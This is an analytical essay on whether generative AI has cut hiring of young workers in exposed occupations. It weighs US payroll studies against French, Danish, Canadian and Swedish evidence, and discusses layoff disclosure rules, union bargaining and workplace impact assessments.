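Employment can fall because more people leave or because firms hire fewer. Among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, the rate of leaving fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs, while a gap in hiring opened between the two groups after 2022. Base pay hardly diverged, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

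The researchers also used an index that Anthropic publishes from conversations with its model Claude, which separates requests to do a task (automation) from requests for help with one. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use leaned towards automation. Requests for help had no such link, and for workers over 40 they were associated with slightly faster employment growth. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, but it relies on one company's users and on Claude's own sorting of their requests.

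### The comparison within firms

The 19% gap comes from comparing occupations across all the firms together. It could arise without AI if young people in exposed jobs tended to work for companies that were doing badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared groups within the same firm. If a company has a bad year and cuts every group of young staff by 10%, the cut doesn't affect this comparison. A difference appears only if, for example, the company's young programmers fare worse than its young warehouse staff.

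The first version of the paper featured this comparison as its main result, a relative decline of 13%, and a later version raised the figure to 16%. The latest figure, 19%, measures something different, so the three figures do not show a steady rise. The within-firm result has weakened. After the researchers improved their matching of job titles to occupations, they estimated a fall of about 7% for the most exposed group and 11% for the next. When they applied the stricter sample rules of August 2025 to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed group was about 5%, which is small enough to be chance, compared with about 11% originally under the same rules.

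ADP removes firms' names before it shares the records, so the team cannot tell which firms use AI. An occupation's exposure score reflects what a language model could do, whether or not an employer uses one. As a partial substitute for firm-level data, the team grouped US states by how much their workers use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. Heavy-use states probably also have more technology companies, which could have cut jobs for other reasons.

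### Studies that found smaller effects or none

Official US surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones in the ADP payroll records. In the American Community Survey, a government survey of households, the difference was only 2.2 points and could have been zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They differ most on education, health and public administration, and a change in how the government weights its survey may explain part of that difference. Even so, the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole US economy, especially because ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs.

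French hiring records show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, hires of people aged 21 to 29 were down 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. But departures of young people from permanent jobs had also fallen, by 23% and 6% respectively. Employers have fewer jobs to fill when workers stay, so this may explain some of the drop in hiring.

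The newspaper's headline figure is 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. If that is the whole 28% fall in exposed occupations, they previously had about 268,000 hires a year. Hiring in the least exposed occupations fell by 7.5%, and the same percentage fall in exposed occupations would have removed about 20,000 hires. The remaining 55,000 or so could be due to AI or anything else specific to exposed occupations.

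Bergeaud and colleagues also compared employers and found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. Such a comparison can miss displacement. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 extra documents ordered from the agency serving online shops would otherwise have gone to rivals without the tool, whose workers translate 100 documents each. The rivals need 30 fewer workers, while the agency has added 26. Comparing the agency with its rivals would suggest that AI creates jobs, although the industry has lost four.

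The Danish evidence is more reassuring. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It found almost no change in either and ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. However, the records end in 2024, before much of the widening in the US data. The study also covers people who have jobs, so it would find little if the harm falls on people looking for their first one.

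In the United States, the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people were moving between occupations unusually fast and found no clear disruption since ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the payroll study, because national totals can change little even when one age group falls well behind. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of ADP's sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A shortfall of 21 percentage points among those workers amounts to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 1.2% of all employment.

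Canadian researchers disagree more directly. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from Statistics Canada, found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The agency's November 2026 study of youth hiring found little evidence that AI had caused the decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported that month in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

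Researchers at the Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while people lost or left jobs there at about the same rate as elsewhere. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 and 13.9 points in 2025. Both Canadian findings can be right if hiring fell everywhere but fell further in exposed jobs. But the pandemic came between the two periods, so the comparison cannot show that the change began when chatbots arrived.

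### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Critics responded to the 2025 paper immediately (Fortune, 2026). Two economists at Google, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, suggested interest rates as an alternative explanation. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and more expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adding information about each occupation to their model. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations for 22- to 25-year-olds, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

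| Differences between occupations that the model allows for | Gap, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. This test is imperfect because the measure of sensitivity comes from earlier rate changes that mainly affected goods-producing industries, while most of the exposed jobs are in offices. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

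The gap is essentially unchanged when the team leaves out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller without technology firms, so those firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic and later cutbacks seem to explain little of it. In the longer records, which start in 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. A return to normal could account for only the first 13 points of that fall, which were complete by late 2022. The other 17 took relative employment in the exposed occupations well below its level before the rise.

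Education is a more serious problem for the claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and controlling for education halves the gap. If recent graduates learned less because of the pandemic, employers might hire fewer of them regardless of AI. But AI is good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove some of AI's real effect. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which worse-prepared graduates cannot explain.

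The choice of exposure measure matters less. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 10% to 13%, depending on which of five alternative measures is used. These measures all describe what AI can do or what people ask it to do, so they could all be wrong in the same way about who has lost work because of it.

A weaker economy surely explains part of the fall in hiring. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to the economy, but reports that young people are finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields while older workers' employment there is rising. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over two years in the United States and France even as the industry's output has grown. Weak demand would normally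 reduce both employment and output.

The evidence supports some effect of AI on young people's hiring, but it is too weak to say that AI caused the whole 19% gap. Three findings count against attributing even most of the gap to AI: it halves when the model includes education, it is much smaller in the national survey, and the comparison within firms has weakened. AI is still the simplest single explanation for why young workers were affected and older ones in the same occupations were not, why the effect grew for more than three years, and why it was strongest where people use AI to replace a task.

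### Asking employers whether AI caused a layoff

A government could ask employers why they are cutting jobs. New York State requires larger companies to give notice before a mass layoff, and in March 2025 it added a question to the form about whether "technological innovation or automation" was a cause. By early 2026 no company had answered yes, although the companies filing notices included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, whose executives had spoken openly about AI reducing the need for staff. Connecticut adopted a similar disclosure rule in 2026.

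Companies gain nothing by saying that automation replaced workers they laid off. Saying so could bring bad publicity, trouble with a union or awkward questions from politicians, and nobody checks when a company denies it. Many companies can also deny it without lying. A firm might dismiss 200 people to save money for data centres, or because managers expect AI to do the work in a year. In neither case has automation replaced anyone yet. When a company loses a customer and buys an AI tool in the same month, its managers may not know how many of the layoffs would have happened without the tool.

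Companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to investors, who may prefer to hear that AI has made a company efficient than that its managers hired too many people or that sales are poor. The French Treasury notes that the first redundancies linked to AI have been mainly in finance and IT, and that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons (DG Trésor's full text). A company can therefore credit AI to shareholders and deny its role on a government form. Officials could at least compare the two statements and ask about any contradiction.

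The lack of yes answers in New York might mean that AI has caused no mass layoffs there, or that the question fails to detect them. Either way, it is almost no evidence about hiring. Gizmodo reports an Irish government finding that AI's effects on employment have come mainly through "changes in hiring and entry". The same article says that the accountancy firm PwC dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026, and that its global chairman gave AI as the reason. Layoff notices would not include those jobs because nobody had been hired to do them.

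A hypothetical company has 100 junior employees, loses a quarter of them each year, and normally hires 25 replacements. If it starts using AI and hires only 15 a year, it will have 90 junior employees after one year and about 83 after two. It has dismissed nobody, so it never has to file a layoff notice. The people it would otherwise have hired don't know that they lost a job this way, so they cannot complain or sue, and they may blame themselves.

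The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a US Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report how many people they have laid off, hired and retrained because of AI, and how many positions they have left unfilled for the same reason. The number of unfilled positions would be the most valuable of these figures and the easiest to manipulate. A manager who once expected to hire 25 people and now plans to hire 15 can report ten unfilled positions or none, depending on whether the original plan counts.

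A better rule would require companies to report staffing figures and leave researchers to work out the causes of any changes. Companies already know how many people they hired, how many left, and the age and occupation of most of them. If they reported these numbers every three months, along with the date they introduced any major AI system, researchers could compare similar employers before and after. Companies could still misstate the dates, but they would find it harder to hide that they had halved graduate recruitment.

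### Usage data, surveys and linked records

AI companies know which tasks people give to their products, which is why Anthropic's index was useful to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. But a log of conversations cannot show what happened at the user's workplace. A request to write 50 product descriptions looks the same whether it comes from an employee with too much work or from an owner who has just let a copywriter go. The company publishing the data also chooses the categories and has a commercial interest in how the public sees the data.

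Employers' answers to surveys about AI and jobs depend heavily on the question. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In a wider survey of the euro area, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster growth in employment. This does not show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may have more money for new technology. In Canada, almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon*, but a firm could truthfully give that answer even if it had hired two fewer graduates.

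Linking such surveys to payroll or tax records is the most promising approach, because the employer reports only whether and how it uses AI, and the records show what happened to staff. France and Denmark can do this because their governments hold detailed records on nearly every job. In the United States, most states collect wage records for unemployment insurance but don't ask for the worker's occupation. Adding job titles to these records would be a cheap way to extend the payroll study to employers that ADP does not serve.

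The Brussels think tank CEPS plans to repeat the US study with European payroll data from the company Acerta. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes updated employment trends from the ADP records on its *Canaries dashboard*, but outsiders cannot examine the records. ADP also helps fund the lab and can review papers to keep confidential information out.

Even perfect records would not show what would have happened without AI. Comparing more exposed jobs with less exposed ones assumes that both would otherwise have followed the same path, and the pandemic showed that they can diverge for other reasons. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is difficult because the two groups also differ in other ways, and it misses any jobs that adopters take from their rivals. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a result that appears under both deserves more confidence than one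 that appears under only one.

### Bargaining and consultation

Workers' representatives can sometimes act before the damage appears in statistics. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring writers to use AI or paying a writer less by treating a machine's draft as the original work. The union had to persuade the studios to accept these limits, but it did not have to prove that anyone had lost a job to AI.

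EU law requires employers to consult workers' representatives and give reasons before collective redundancies. The EU AI Act also requires employers to inform workers before introducing a high-risk system at work. But its list of high-risk uses in employment covers software that recruits, assesses or manages people, for example by ranking them for promotion, and not software that only does their work. The agencies' translation tool could therefore make 12 people redundant without counting as high-risk.

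Worker representatives can ask for information that researchers never see, such as next year's recruitment plan. But a union answers to its current members, who may prefer a hiring freeze to layoffs. The payroll records suggest that US employers have made roughly that choice without negotiation. Consultation protects employees better than job seekers, unless the agreement sets a minimum number of trainees or graduates each year.

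### Impact assessments at work

A workplace impact assessment would be a form of process audit. Before introducing an AI system, the employer would write down which tasks the system is meant to take over, how many people do them now, how many vacancies the company expected to fill, and what it will do for staff whose work disappears. A year later, an auditor would compare the plan with the payroll. This would partly solve the problem with layoff notices, because the employer would have recorded its hiring plans before it had a reason to revise them.

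An audit could also estimate how many people a company would have hired without an AI system. Suppose a bank with 40 similar branches gives an AI assistant to 20 of them, chosen at random. In the year before, each half hired 100 people. In the year after, the branches with the assistant hire 60 people and the others hire 85. Hiring fell by 40 in the first group and by 15 in the second, so the assistant accounts for 25 of the 40 lost hires. Looking only at the branches with the assistant would attribute all 40 to it. Companies often introduce software in stages, so many could collect this evidence at little extra cost.

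The result would still be too low if head office, impressed by the assistant, froze recruitment in all 40 branches. An assessment also covers only one company. At the agency serving online shops, an auditor would correctly report 26 new jobs and would have no reason to visit the rivals that needed 30 fewer people. Many employers may share responsibility for a graduate's difficulty finding work. If 50 companies each hire two fewer beginners, each company's auditor will describe the change as minor, while 100 people are still looking for work. The harm becomes visible only when someone combines the records, as with applicants rejected by every employer that uses the same screening test.
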